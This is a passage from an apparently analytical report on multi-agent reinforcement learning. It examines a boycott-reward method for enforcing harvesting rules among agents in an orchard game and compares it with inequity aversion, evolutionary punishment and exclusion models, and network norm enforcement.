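The number of boycotters also shrinks as the number of defectors grows. In a group of five, a lone defector faces four compliant agents, each giving its harvest a weight of $B$. Two defectors face three compliant agents, each giving each defector's harvest a weight of $B/2$. The total weight on each defector falls from $4B$ to $1.5B$, so an agent risks less by defecting when another agent already defects. Sun and colleagues' third experiment, which has ten agents and up to two defectors, uses $B=2$, so each compliant agent still gives each of two defectors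 a weight of 1.

The average also creates a loophole. A flagged agent that harvests nothing still adds one to the denominator, so it halves the weight on a lone defector. Someone who owned two agents could have one break the quota once and then stand idle while the other harvested freely. Wrongly flagging a compliant agent would weaken the boycott of a real defector in the same way.

Replacing the average with a sum would remove the dilution, since each apple denied to a defector would count for $B$ however many defectors there were. But the penalty would grow with the number of defectors. At any given moment, most of the defectors' picking happens out of an agent's reach, so the agent can do nothing about most of that penalty. The extra penalty would therefore make it harder for the agent to learn which of its own actions helped.

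### Envy as a motive for punishment

Sun and colleagues were not the first to make agents punish one another by changing their rewards. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike unequal outcomes. Each agent learns from:

$$u_i=r_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j-e_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i-e_j,0)$$

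Here $e_j$ is a running total of agent $j$'s rewards in which older rewards count for progressively less. The first penalty applies when other agents are ahead, and the second applies when the agent itself is ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare the first to envy and the second to guilt.

The envious agents played a five-player harvesting game similar to Perolat and colleagues', in which any agent could fine another with a beam that took 1 point from its user and 50 from its target. When agents over-harvested and scored higher than the others, the envious agents fined them, so over-harvesting no longer benefited them. A single envious agent among the five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, but the fines used up a large part of what the group gained.

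The boycott reward differs from envy first in whom it targets. An envious agent resents anyone who is ahead, for whatever reason. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, show how this goes wrong when agents are not alike. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, one prisoner has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If he betrays the other prisoner, he serves five years and his victim serves three, so comparing their sentences makes the betrayer look like the wronged party. Demir and colleagues therefore measure each agent's reward against the range of rewards that agent can get.

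The second orchard experiment has a similar asymmetry. Even when everyone follows the diminishing-reward rule, the strong agent gathers more than the weaker ones, so envious weak agents would punish it for its strength. Compliant agents with the boycott reward have no reason to obstruct it unless the detector flags it, and no reason to obstruct one another. Envious agents sometimes do obstruct one another. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) reports an example from a seven-agent harvesting game with the same 1-to-50 beam. Inequality-averse agents that could see everyone's true rewards almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's total return averaged −1,935.

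Hughes and colleagues divide by the number of other agents, so the weight on a single over-harvester shrinks as the group grows, even if everyone else behaves well. The boycott reward instead gives a lone defector a weight of $B$ regardless of group size.

Timing matters for both penalties. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy penalty so that it no longer coincided with the over-harvesting, it no longer led to effective policing. A flagged agent receives the boycott penalty at the same step it picks an apple, so the penalty should be easy to learn from. But the agent receives no penalty until the detector flags it, and the detector for the diminishing-reward rule is less accurate when it has seen only a few steps.

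The largest difference is the means of punishment. Hughes and colleagues' agents can give up 1 point of reward to destroy 50 of a rival's. Agents in the orchard have no action this lopsided. In the example above, contesting an apple leaves the defector 0.6 apples worse off on average and the boycotter 0.4, a ratio of 1.5 to 1.

### Seeing what others earn

To compute the boycott penalty during training, an agent needs to know what each flagged agent gains at every step, in addition to the labels. Once trained, it acts on only the labels and its ordinary observations, but it needs the information about gains again whenever it resumes learning. In their earlier work on diminishing rewards, Sun and colleagues aimed for a method that didn't require agents to know one another's rewards. They objected to a rival method because making all rewards visible might be very costly in practice.

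The requirement to know other agents' rewards is fairly easy to meet in the orchard. Every apple is worth 1 to everyone, so an agent that can count a defector's apples knows the defector's reward. Where rewards are private, Mohamed and colleagues suggest that agents estimate them. Each agent trains a model to predict its own reward from what it observes and does. It then applies the model to what another agent observes and does, which gives an estimate of what it would have earned in the other's place. These estimates replace the true rewards in formulas such as the one for inequity aversion.

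Mohamed and colleagues tested this in a game in which five agents must clean a river before apples will grow. Groups that used estimated rewards produced about as much as groups that saw the true rewards. The estimates worked less well in the harvesting game, partly because the large penalty for being hit by the beam dominated what the models learned. Agents still need to see one another's observations and actions during training, so the method hides little besides rewards. Demir and colleagues replaced knowledge of everyone's rewards with local social feedback, and their agents did about as well as agents with global information.

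Nobody in these studies tried such estimates in a boycott, where the quota could make them less accurate. A compliant agent never takes more than three apples at a time, so its model would have no examples of the catches of four or five that make another agent a defector, and might well underestimate them. Differences in how much agents value apples would probably matter less. In another test, two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1, so the other three estimated those two agents' gains at half their true value. In a boycott, a consistent error of this kind would act like a smaller $B$.

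### The quota experiment

Sun and colleagues first tested the boycott reward in the orchard with the apple quota, which four agents followed and the fifth broke. The compliant agents trained with a boycotting ratio of 0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0.

Each agent saw the 5-by-5 area around it and received the positions of all other agents and apples, so a compliant agent could locate the defector anywhere on the grid. All 33 of its actions were ways of moving or gathering, so it could not attack.

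All the agents learned with double duelling deep Q-learning. The "double" part separates choosing the next action from estimating its value, which reduces overestimates. The "duelling" part estimates how good a situation is separately from how much each action adds. Sun and colleagues chose this method because it learned faster than two alternatives they tried. They trained the agents for 30,000 episodes of 1,000 steps and then averaged the harvests over 100 episodes.

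| Boycotting ratio | Compliant agents (average) | Defector | Defector's gain over complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no boycott) | 976.0 | 1,063.3 | +78.6 |
| 0.5 | 963.8 | 1,013.9 | +29.2 |
| 1.0 | 949.5 | 891.7 | −93.0 |
| 1.5 | 948.6 | 871.7 | −113.0 |
| 2.0 | 909.9 | 818.0 | −166.7 |

The last column compares the defector's harvest with the 984.7 apples that each agent gathers when all five comply. An agent still gains by defecting at a ratio of 0.5 but loses by it at 1.0 and above. Linear interpolation between those two ratios would put the break-even point at about 0.6.

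The defector was also a learning agent, so it had 30,000 episodes to find better ways around the boycott. But it could not become compliant, because Sun and colleagues had fixed its type. The table therefore shows that an agent would be better off complying, but not that a learning agent would discover this.

A defector may not learn that compliance pays. A single breach makes an agent a defector, so the label may last for the rest of the episode. If it does, a defector that tries restraint halfway through would gather fewer apples and still face the boycott. It would have to comply from the start of an episode to learn that compliance pays, and an agent that explores by occasionally acting at random will rarely do so for long.

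The benefit of reform is also partly hypothetical. The figure of 984.7 comes from a group in which nobody defected and nobody boycotted. The boycotting agents always trained with a defector, so they had little practice at harvesting without one. If the defector reformed, the others might not immediately return to normal harvesting.

Finally, these figures depend on the quota's error-free detector, since detection errors weaken deterrence.

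### The diminishing-reward experiment

The second experiment used the same setting with the diminishing-reward rule. Four weaker agents complied with the rule, and the strong agent ignored it. The last column compares the strong agent's harvest with the 887.2 apples it would gather by complying.

| Boycotting ratio | Weaker, compliant agents (average) | Strong defector | Defector's gain over complying |
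|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no boycott) | 795.5 | 1,110.0 | +222.8 |
| 0.5 | 791.2 | 1,045.0 | +157.8 |
| 1.0 | 777.8 | 969.0 | +81.8 |
| 1.5 | 762.2 | 869.6 | −17.6 |
| 2.0 | 703.1 | 859.6 | −27.6 |

Complying now earns the strong agent more than defecting only at ratios of 1.5 and above. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the agent's greater strength. Its larger gain from defecting, before boycott losses, seems to matter more than any ability to withstand the boycott. At a ratio of 1.0, the strong agent lost 141 apples to the boycott, compared with 172 for the defector in the quota experiment. Even if it had lost 172, defecting would still have left it about 51 apples ahead. The two experiments also use different rules, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of strength.

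A successful boycott leaves the strong agent with slightly fewer apples than it would have gathered by complying, but not with fewer than its neighbours. At a ratio of 1.5, it still gathers 107 more apples than they do on average.

The weaker agents, which the rule should protect, lose more in an episode of boycott than they would gain in an episode of compliance. At a ratio of 1.5, each gathers 33 fewer apples during a boycott than if it had let the strong agent cheat. If the threat made the strong agent comply, each would gather 796.2 apples instead of 795.5. Each would therefore need almost 50 episodes of compliance to recover what it lost in one episode of boycott.

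The margin at a ratio of 1.5 is also very small. The strong agent loses 17.6 apples by defecting, or 2 per cent of its harvest, and Sun and colleagues give no error bars for either table. Averaging over 100 episodes evens out luck within episodes, such as where new trees appear, but not luck in training, where the same agents can learn quite different habits from different random starting points. Researchers measure that variation by training the whole group several times.

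Mohamed and colleagues tuned the strength of each social term on a few training runs, then trained eight new groups with the chosen setting and reported 95 per cent confidence intervals. In one case, a weak social term was enough for cooperation in the tuning runs, but the new groups reached only about half of the best possible return. A boycotting ratio that barely works in one training run could fail in the same way. The quota experiment is safer because the defector loses 93 apples, or 9 per cent, at a ratio of 1.0.

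### The price of a boycott

In both tables, the compliant agents' harvests fall along with the defector's. Sun and colleagues explain that a higher ratio draws these agents away from their own best harvest and towards the apples that the defector is likely to want. The next table compares the four compliant agents' total loss with the defector's loss, both relative to the same group without a boycott.

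| Boycotting ratio | Quota: compliant agents' loss | Quota: defector's loss | Diminishing reward: compliant agents' loss | Diminishing reward: defector's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 49 | 17 | 65 |
| 1.0 | 106 | 172 | 71 | 141 |
| 1.5 | 110 | 192 | 133 | 240 |
| 2.0 | 264 | 245 | 370 | 250 |

In the quota experiment, at a ratio of 1.0, the compliant agents give up about 106 apples an episode and the defector loses 172, or about 1.6 for each apple they give up. At a ratio of 2.0, they give up 264 apples and the defector loses 245. The last increase, from 1.5 to 2.0, is especially wasteful because the compliant agents give up another 155 apples and the defector loses another 54. In the diminishing-reward experiment, with the same increase, they give up 236 more apples and the defector loses only 10 more.

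Heavy boycotts thus add little deterrence for the losses they cause. To deter defection with the smallest losses, the agents would use the lowest ratio that makes it unprofitable, plus some margin for detection errors and unlucky training runs. That ratio differs between the two experiments. The agents would have to find it by trial and error, since it depends on the rule, the defector's strength and, because of dilution, the number of defectors.

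The boycotters do not gain all the apples that the defector loses. At a ratio of 1.0 in the quota experiment, the five agents together gather about 278 fewer apples than without a boycott, or 5.6 per cent of the total. At 2.0 they gather 510 fewer, or about 10 per cent. The defector's cheating did not reduce the group's harvest. The boycott is therefore justified in this orchard only if it deters cheating, or if the quota has long-term benefits that a 1,000-step episode does not capture.

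At a ratio of 0.5, an agent should give up at most half an apple of its own for each apple the defector loses, yet the table shows that the four compliant agents together gave up about one for each. They may have got in one another's way while chasing the same apples, and no agent's reward includes the resulting loss. They lost only 12 apples each, though, so this could also be chance.

The harvests also suggest that the compliant agents relied partly on one another to obstruct the defector. At a ratio of 1.0, an agent's mental reward over an episode is roughly its own harvest minus the defector's. The agents trained at this ratio scored 949.5 − 891.7 = 57.8 on that measure, while those trained at a ratio of 2.0 would have scored 909.9 − 818.0 = 91.9. All four agents at a ratio of 1.0 would therefore have earned higher mental rewards if they had all boycotted harder. Imperfect training could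 explain this, but so could the form of the reward. Each agent's mental reward rises when the defector loses an apple, whichever agent took it, but only the agent that obstructs the defector gives up apples of its own.

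## When compliance becomes an equilibrium, and how many compliant agents that takes

In the five-agent orchard, only one agent broke the rule. When several agents are free to break it, the best choice for each may depend on what the others do. In their third experiment, Sun and colleagues let two of ten agents choose whether to comply or defect, and asked which combinations are Nash equilibria.

### From simulations to a payoff matrix

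Nobody can work out the orchard's payoffs on paper, because they depend on what ten neural networks learn over thousands of episodes. Empirical game-theoretic analysis estimates such payoffs by simulation. The analyst picks a short list of strategies for each player, simulates the combinations and enters each player's average payoff in a table, then looks for equilibria in the table as if it were an ordinary one-shot game (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024, *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*). A strategy here is a whole way of behaving, such as always bidding half of an item's value, rather than a single move.

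Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used the method on a two-player game in which agents gather apples and can temporarily knock each other out with a beam. Agents trained where apples were plentiful rarely used the beam and counted as cooperators, while those trained where apples were scarce used it often and counted as defectors. They then drew agents from both pools and matched them against each other, repeating this until the averages settled.

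Sun and colleagues instead trained a new group of ten agents for each cell of the table. The payoffs therefore reflect how the other agents adapted to the defectors, but Sun and colleagues mention only one round of training per cell.

### Two free agents among ten

The experiment used the apple quota and its error-free detector. Eight agents always complied. The other two could each comply or defect, and Sun and colleagues recorded those two agents' harvests, first without a boycott and then with a boycotting ratio of 2. Each cell gives agent 1's harvest, then agent 2's.

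| No boycott | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 complies | 728.1, 728.1 | 677.4, 935.0 |
| Agent 1 defects | 935.0, 677.4 | 844.2, 844.2 |

| Boycott, ratio 2 | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 complies | 728.1, 728.1 | 683.1, 481.0 |
| Agent 1 defects | 481.0, 683.1 | 677.8, 677.8 |

Without a boycott, an agent gains 206.9 apples by defecting if the other agent complies (935.0 against 728.1) and 166.8 if the other defects (844.2 against 677.4). Defecting is better either way, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

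Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is also better for both agents. Each gathers 116.1 more apples than when both comply, so the quota doesn't benefit either of them. The game fails two of the conditions that Leibo and colleagues set for a social dilemma: mutual cooperation must beat both mutual defection and taking turns at exploiting each other.

Any harm falls on the eight fixed agents, whose harvests Sun and colleagues do not report. In the matrix, when one of the two free agents defects, the other loses 50.7 apples by staying compliant. If each fixed agent loses as much, the nine compliant agents together lose about 456 apples while the defector gains 207. Defection would then reduce the total harvest, which it did not do in the five-agent orchard.

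The boycott reverses the best replies, so complying is now better whatever the other agent does. An agent that defects loses 247.1 apples if the other complies and 5.3 if the other defects. Mutual compliance becomes the only equilibrium in the table. Since the ten agents are equally capable, the same comparison should hold for any one of them that defects alone, so universal compliance should be an equilibrium for the whole group.

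### A second defector shelters the first

The two margins differ greatly because the boycott is much weaker against two defectors than against one. A lone defector's harvest falls from 935.0 to 481.0 apples, a loss of 454. When two agents defect, each loses only 166.4 apples, because the averaged penalty puts half as much weight on each defector and one fewer agent complies.

A defector therefore benefits when a second agent also defects. The first defector's harvest rises from 481.0 to 677.8 apples, while the second agent's falls by only 5.3. If the first defector could give the second six apples in return for defecting, it would still come out about 191 apples ahead.

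The pair still can't gain by defecting together from the start. Each would gather 677.8 apples instead of 728.1, so an owner of both agents would lose about 101 apples. But if one agent were already defecting and its owner couldn't change that, the owner would do better to let the other defect too, since their combined harvest would rise from 1,164.1 to 1,355.6.

### How far to trust the matrix

An equilibrium in an estimated payoff table may not be an equilibrium of the real game. Wellman and colleagues illustrate this with 100 randomly generated auction games. With 100 simulated plays per combination of strategies, many apparent equilibria were spurious, and these steadily disappeared as the number of plays rose to 1,000.

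If every payoff in the table is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, the difference between any two payoffs is within $2\varepsilon$ of its true value. The finding that mutual compliance is an equilibrium depends on a difference of 247.1 apples, so it would hold even if each payoff were off by 120 apples. The finding that an agent also harvests more by complying when the other agent defects depends on a difference of 5.3 apples, so errors of 2.7 apples, or 0.4 per cent of a harvest, could reverse it.

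The small margin in favor of compliance exists only because the compliant agent's own harvest is 5.7 apples higher with the boycott than without it, a difference that could easily be chance with one training run per cell. Against two defectors, the boycott takes 166.4 apples from each, slightly less than the 166.8 that an agent gains by becoming the second defector. If the margin were actually negative, mutual defection would be a second equilibrium, and the game would be a stag hunt, in which each player does best to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects.

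It is also unclear whether the compliant free agent joins the boycott. In their conclusion, Sun and colleagues call the boycotting strategy a new regulation, which implies that a compliant agent must take part. Yet this agent seems to lose nothing by boycotting, while each compliant agent in the five-agent orchard gave up 66 apples at the same ratio. Perhaps each agent has less boycotting to do when nine share it, or perhaps the free agent kept the quota and left the boycott to the other eight. If it left the boycott to them, losing only six apples by taking part would be enough to make defecting the better reply to a defector.

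Because everyone is retrained for each cell, "equilibrium" here also refers to long-run incentives. In the cell where all ten comply, nobody is ever flagged, so the agents never practise boycotting. An agent that began to defect after such training would at first meet neighbours that had not learned to obstruct it. The figure of 481.0 apples is its harvest after they have learned, so the matrix is a poor guide to the first episodes after a breach.

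The matrix also doesn't show how easily an agent learns each strategy. Leibo and colleagues compared their apple game with a hunting game in which two wolves catch more valuable prey together. Both games can produce the payoff matrix of a prisoner's dilemma. But agents with larger neural networks defected more in the apple game, where the difficult skill is aiming the beam, and less in the hunting game, where the difficult skill is cooperating.

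Finally, the table includes only one way of defecting, and another might still do better than complying. Researchers who use this method often search for new strategies automatically, for example by training an agent against the current equilibrium and adding it to the table. Sun and colleagues did not do this. In the orchard, it would mean letting an agent take any number of apples while training it against neighbours that already know how to boycott.

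### Estimating the threshold

Sun and colleagues leave open how many agents must comply before compliance is in an agent's own interest. The estimate below is this report's own rough calculation from their matrices.

Suppose that $m$ compliant agents boycott $d$ defectors. Each boycotter divides its effort among the defectors, so let each defector lose $bm/d$ apples, where $b$ is what one boycotter can take from a lone defector. If an agent gains $g$ by defecting when nobody boycotts it, compliance pays when

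$$\frac{bm}{d}\ \geq\ g \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{m}{m+d}\ \geq\ \frac{g}{g+b}$$

The left-hand side of the second inequality is the compliant share of the group, counting the agent that is deciding as a defector.

The matrices give two estimates of $b$. Nine boycotters took 454 apples from a lone defector, or about 50 each. Eight boycotters took 166.4 from each of two defectors, or about 42 each in total. The estimates are close enough for the formula to be useful, though two data points can't confirm it. If $g$ is 167, the gain when one other agent already defects, the required share is between 77 and 80 per cent.

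With three defectors and seven boycotters, each defector would lose between 97 and 118 apples. If defecting still brought in 167 apples, the third defector would have a net gain of 49 to 70, so the boycott would fail.

No experiment included a third defector, so this is an extrapolation and depends on its assumptions. The gain from defecting may shrink as defectors compete for the same apples. It fell from 207 to 167 with the second defector, and another fall of the same size would leave 127, putting the third defector only 9 to 30 apples ahead. And if the free agents never boycotted, the lone defector faced eight boycotters and $b$ could be as high as 57. A third defector would then lose about 132 apples and might be deterred.

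A direct measurement would be better. *SocialJax* (2025), a set of test environments for social dilemmas, plots the average reward from cooperating and from defecting against the number of other agents that cooperate. Making the same plot for the orchard would require training groups with zero to nine other compliant agents, several times each. Any threshold would appear where the two lines cross.

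### The assumption that 80 per cent comply

All three experiments assume that at least 80 per cent of the agents comply. By the estimate above, this is close to the lowest share at which the ten-agent boycott works. Sun and colleagues argue that a method that succeeds at 80 per cent will also succeed at higher shares. The matrices support this, since a lone defector loses far more than each of two defectors does. But this gives no reason to expect the method to succeed at 70 per cent.

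Their grounds for choosing 80 per cent are thin. They describe it as a fairly low bound for human society, because it would mean that one person in five disobeys the law. But generally law-abiding people may still ignore a particular rule that costs them a lot of money or effort. They also cite as motivation a chapter by Tumer, in *Designing Agent Utilities for Coordinated, Scalable and Robust Multi-Agent Systems*. The chapter is about agents that share a common goal and may break down, such as large numbers of cheap, faulty sensors. In one test, half of the agents fail midway and the system's performance declines only gradually. Defection differs from such breakdowns because one agent's success at it makes it more attractive to others.

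The required share also depends on the rule, and is higher when an agent gains more by breaking it. In the five-agent quota experiment, defecting gained an agent 78.6 apples, and at a ratio of 2 each of the four boycotters took about 61 from the defector, so the formula gives a threshold of 56 per cent. Under the diminishing-reward rule, the strong agent gained 222.8 apples by defecting, and the formula gives 78 per cent.

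### Two stable outcomes

If the threshold is real, the same agents with the same rule can end up in either lasting compliance or lasting defection. Above the threshold, a defector gains by reforming, which strengthens the boycott against the remaining defectors. Below it, a compliant agent gains by defecting, which weakens the boycott further. Sun and colleagues acknowledge in the conference version of their work that if too few agents support a regulation, boycotting will not work and eventually all agents will defect.

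General defection would be hard to escape because several agents would have to switch to compliance together. A single compliant agent among nine defectors would spread its effort so thinly that each defector lost only about five apples, and none would have a reason to comply. General compliance is more robust against single breaches, but a joint breach could end it. If three of the ten agents ran the same faulty software and began to break the quota at once, the other seven might each find it profitable to join them.

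A higher boycotting ratio increases $b$ and so lowers the threshold, but compliant agents also lose apples by boycotting, which may drive some of them to defect. Sun and colleagues compare raising the ratio to raising a tax rate, which brings in more money but tempts more people to evade the tax. They expect the ratio and the compliant share to settle into a "dynamic equilibrium", which they leave to later work.

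The five-agent quota experiment gives a rough estimate of this trade-off. If another agent is already defecting, an agent that complies also loses $c$ by boycotting. Compliance then requires $bm/d\geq g+c$, which raises the required share to $(g+c)/(g+c+b)$. The table uses the measured losses at each ratio and assumes that $g$ and $c$ do not change with the number of defectors.

| Boycotting ratio | Taken by each boycotter ($b$) | Cost to each boycotter ($c$) | Share needed if boycotting were free | Share needed with its cost |
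|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 12 | 86% | 88% |
| 1.0 | 43 | 27 | 65% | 71% |
| 1.5 | 48 | 27 | 62% | 69% |
| 2.0 | 61 | 66 | 56% | 70% |

Doubling the ratio from 1 to 2 would lower the threshold by nine percentage points if boycotting did not reduce the boycotters' own rewards. With that loss included, the threshold barely changes. At every ratio, it is above 60 per cent, the share of compliant agents left when two in five defect. By this estimate, a second defector in the five-agent orchard would profit at any boycott strength in the range tested.

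### Thresholds in evolutionary models

Biologists and economists have studied such thresholds for longer, mostly in models where successful strategies spread through a population by imitation or inheritance. The threshold values from these models do not apply to learning agents in an orchard, but the models help explain what makes a threshold high or low.

Compliance can change abruptly at a threshold. In *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (2025), players on a grid can contribute to common projects with their neighbours, and some pay to fine those that contribute nothing. When the fine is below about 0.46, defectors take over the whole population. Just above that value, punishers that adjust their severity to the cooperation around them jump from almost none to 80 per cent of the population, and defectors fall below 20 per cent. If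 the punishers become harsher where defectors surround them, the critical fine rises to about 0.54. Similarly, a boycotting ratio slightly below its critical value might produce no compliance at all.

*Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd et al., 2010) starts from the problem that a lone punisher loses a lot and changes nothing. In its model, people meet in groups of 18 and interact for 25 rounds on average. Those willing to punish begin by signalling this, which slightly reduces their payoff. They punish only if enough others have signalled too, and otherwise they defect like everyone else. With $n_p$ punishers, each expects to lose $k/n_p^2$ per target, so their combined loss, $k/n_p$, also falls as more people take part.

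In the main example, $k$ is 1.5 times what a person gives up to cooperate for one round. A person who punished 17 defectors alone would lose 25.5 times that amount, while four people who punished 14 defectors together would each lose about 1.3 times that amount. Punished defectors then cooperate in later rounds, so the loss is mostly a one-off.

This model also usually has two stable outcomes: a population without punishers, and a mixture of punishers and non-punishers that sustains cooperation. An unstable share lies between them, which punishers must exceed before they can spread. Punishers benefit only in groups where they just reach the required number, because such a group would fall short if any one of them did not take part. When these groups are too rare, punishers lose more by signalling than they gain.

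Punishers who need no more than three partners nevertheless spread even when rare if cooperation yields four times what the cooperator gives up and group members are slightly related, at about the level estimated for human foraging bands. Four punishers in a group of 18 are enough to secure about two thirds of the gains from cooperation that punishers who need more partners can achieve.

That is 22 per cent of the group, far below the 77 to 80 per cent estimated for the orchard. Much of the gap arises because every defector in Boyd et al.'s model receives a full penalty, larger than the net gain from defecting, however many defectors there are, whereas in the orchard a second defector reduces the first one's loss. The orchard's agents also boycott unconditionally, so a compliant minority would keep losing reward in a boycott that had no chance of working. A rule to start only when enough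 others are ready would spare them that loss, but it would not make the boycott stronger.

The result also depends on defectors not retaliating. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) states this objection in its title. Nothing in the orchard prevents a defector from obstructing a compliant agent in return.

*The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) compares fines with expulsion. Groups of $n$ players share a common pot. A contributor pays $c$, the total grows by a factor $r$, and all members receive equal shares. In the paper's example, $n=5$, $r=3$ and $c=1$, so a contributor gets back 0.6 of its payment and has a net cost $\sigma$ of 0.4.

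In the version with fines, each punisher pays $\gamma$ for every defector in its group, and each defector loses $\beta$ to every punisher. If the population contains only punishers and defectors, punishers take over when their share exceeds

$$z=1-\frac{(n-1)\beta-\sigma}{(n-1)(\beta+\gamma)}$$

With a fine of 0.5 and a punishment cost of 0.03, the threshold is about 25 per cent. It would be 60 per cent if punishing cost as much as the fine. The second case is closer to the orchard, where at a ratio of 2 the boycotters gave up about as many apples as the defector lost. No finite fine reduces the threshold to zero, because a rare punisher among defectors always earns less than they do.

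A population that starts above the threshold can later fall below it. Whenever a defector appears, contributors that never punish do slightly better than punishers, so the punishers' share of the contributors gradually shrinks. Once it falls below 20 per cent in this example, defectors can invade and take over.

Exclusion changes this because those who exclude can profit from it. Suppose that a single excluder finds itself with four defectors and removes them all. It pays 1 into the pot, receives the full 3 back and is left with 2, minus the cost of four exclusions. If each exclusion costs less than 0.5, the excluder earns more than the defectors, who get nothing. For a cost of $\bar\gamma$ per exclusion, the threshold that Sasaki and Uchida derive is

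$$z=1-\frac{(r-1)c}{(n-1)\bar\gamma}$$

At a cost of 1, excluders need half of the population. Below a cost of 0.5, the formula gives a negative number, so excluders spread from any starting share and general defection is no longer stable. At these low costs, the occasional defector helps to maintain the excluders, because excluders can then earn more on average than contributors that never exclude anyone. Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2017), in *Competitions between prosocial exclusions and punishments in finite populations*, likewise found that exclusion by individual players always outperformed punishment by individual players.

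These thresholds assume that exclusion never fails, that detecting a defector costs little or nothing, and that one excluder can remove several defectors. Sasaki and Uchida find that the results also hold for some less reliable forms of exclusion. But if each excluder can remove only one defector, a rare excluder takes a net loss, so excluders cannot begin to spread. Exclusion must also cost less in larger groups. With ten members, the highest cost at which excluders can spread from any share falls from 0.5 to about 0.22.

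## Exclusion: refusing to interact with defectors

The compliant agents in the orchard hurt a defector by getting to the apples first, but they lose apples of their own by doing so. An agent that refuses to deal with a defector gives up only what it would have gained from the dealings, if anything. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each player receives 3 if both cooperate, and a lone defector receives 5 while the other player receives 0. A player that always cooperates loses nothing by refusing to play with a defector, because it would receive 0 from every such game.

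Refusing to interact with a defector hurts it only if it needs the other agents for something. A defector in the orchard doesn't, because an agent can pick an apple without anyone's consent. Exclusion suits settings such as trade, where a seller needs buyers, or the board game Diplomacy. Researchers later had Diplomacy agents stop negotiating with players that broke agreements.

Refusal can also hurt the agents who refuse. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) considers groups whose members would rather not shrink the group, so a defector may doubt that the others will expel it. The paper shows that ostracism can still promote cooperation, even over a fixed number of rounds, where the only equilibrium without expulsion is to defect throughout.

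### When the threat of exclusion deters

Suppose that an agent earns $v$ more in each round by dealing with others than it would earn without them. If it cheats, it gains an extra $g$ in that round, and nobody deals with it again. Let $\delta$ be the discount factor (written $\gamma$ in earlier sections). The two courses are worth:

$$\text{comply: } v+\delta v+\delta^2v+\cdots=\frac{v}{1-\delta}\qquad\qquad \text{cheat: } v+g$$

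Complying is at least as good as cheating when

$$g\ \leq\ \frac{\delta v}{1-\delta}\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \delta\ \geq\ \frac{g}{g+v}$$

In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent gains $g=5-3=2$ by cheating a cooperator. If it earns nothing once the others exclude it, $v=3$, so exclusion deters it when $\delta$ is at least 0.4. At $\delta=0.9$, the agent would give up future dealings worth 27 for a gain of 2.

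The threat is much weaker if the agent has a good alternative. If it could earn 2.5 a round elsewhere, $v$ would be only 0.5 and $\delta$ would have to be at least 0.8.

The other agents may also be slow to learn of a violation. If the agent can cheat for $k$ rounds before the others exclude it, the condition becomes $\delta^k\geq g/(g+v)$. With the original numbers and $\delta=0.9$, exclusion deters cheating only if it begins after eight or fewer violations.

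Finally, some agents may go on dealing with a known defector. Suppose that a share $s$ of possible partners refuse, that the defector meets partners at random, and that it cheats everyone who will deal with it. Compliance then pays when

$$\delta s\ \geq\ \frac{g}{g+v}$$

In the example, at least 44 per cent of partners must refuse. But this holds only if the defector cannot choose whom it meets. If it could always find a willing partner, it would lose nothing until everybody refused.

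### Blocking defectors in a network

Agents in a network can cut a defector off from other agents as well as from themselves, because a defector may have to go through them to reach a partner. In *Distributed Norm Enforcement*, Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer (2008) had 100 agents play a prisoner's dilemma with one another over 1,000 rounds. Violators broke the rule, enforcers acted against violators, and "meek" agents kept the rule but went on dealing with violators. Meek agents are second-order free riders because they leave the punishing to others. Enforcers told the agents that had relayed an interaction about any violation in it, and they could block a violator's link in one direction or both.

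Enforcement worked best in tree-shaped networks, which have no loops. Only one path connects any two agents in a tree, so a violator cannot bypass an enforcer on that path.

The same researchers reached the opposite result with more capable violators. In *A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement* (2009), an agent looking for a partner asks a neighbour for a list of that neighbour's contacts, picks one, and continues until it finds someone to interact with. Enforcers always refuse to interact with known violators themselves. They can also take three further measures:

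- Blocking: the enforcer gives a known violator no contacts, so the violator cannot pass through it.
- Protecting: the enforcer leaves known violators off the lists it gives to others.
- Informing: the enforcer sends evidence of a violation to the agents along the path. Both parties sign a record of each interaction, so nobody can invent a violation.

If every agent takes all three measures, a violator can break the rule at most once through each of its neighbours. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues give the example of a forum with 100 members, 500 links and 10 violators. Each member has ten neighbours on average, so the violators can commit about 100 violations. If the members only avoided violators they had already met, each violator could cheat all 99 others once, for a total of 990 violations.

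These limits assume that everyone enforces the rule. The researchers also ran 552,960 simulations with 10 to 200 agents, at most half of them enforcers. In some simulations, violators avoided agents that had reported violations. The table gives the average effect of each change on the violation rate, the share of a violator's possible interactions in which it broke the rule.

| Change | Fall in violation rate (percentage points) |
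|---|---|
| Enforcers rise from 10% to 30% of agents | 8.8 |
| Enforcers rise from 30% to 50% of agents | 9.0 |
| Enforcers protect others from violators | 7.4 |
| Enforcers block violators | 3.1 |
| Enforcers inform agents along the path | 0.3 |
| Random network instead of a tree | 13.4 |

Trees were now the worst shape. An agent at a central point in a tree relays many interactions and so receives many reports. If that agent is a violator, it can use the reports to identify enforcers and look for victims among the other agents, who make up at least half of the population. Because the defector can pick its partners, exclusion by a large minority does little.

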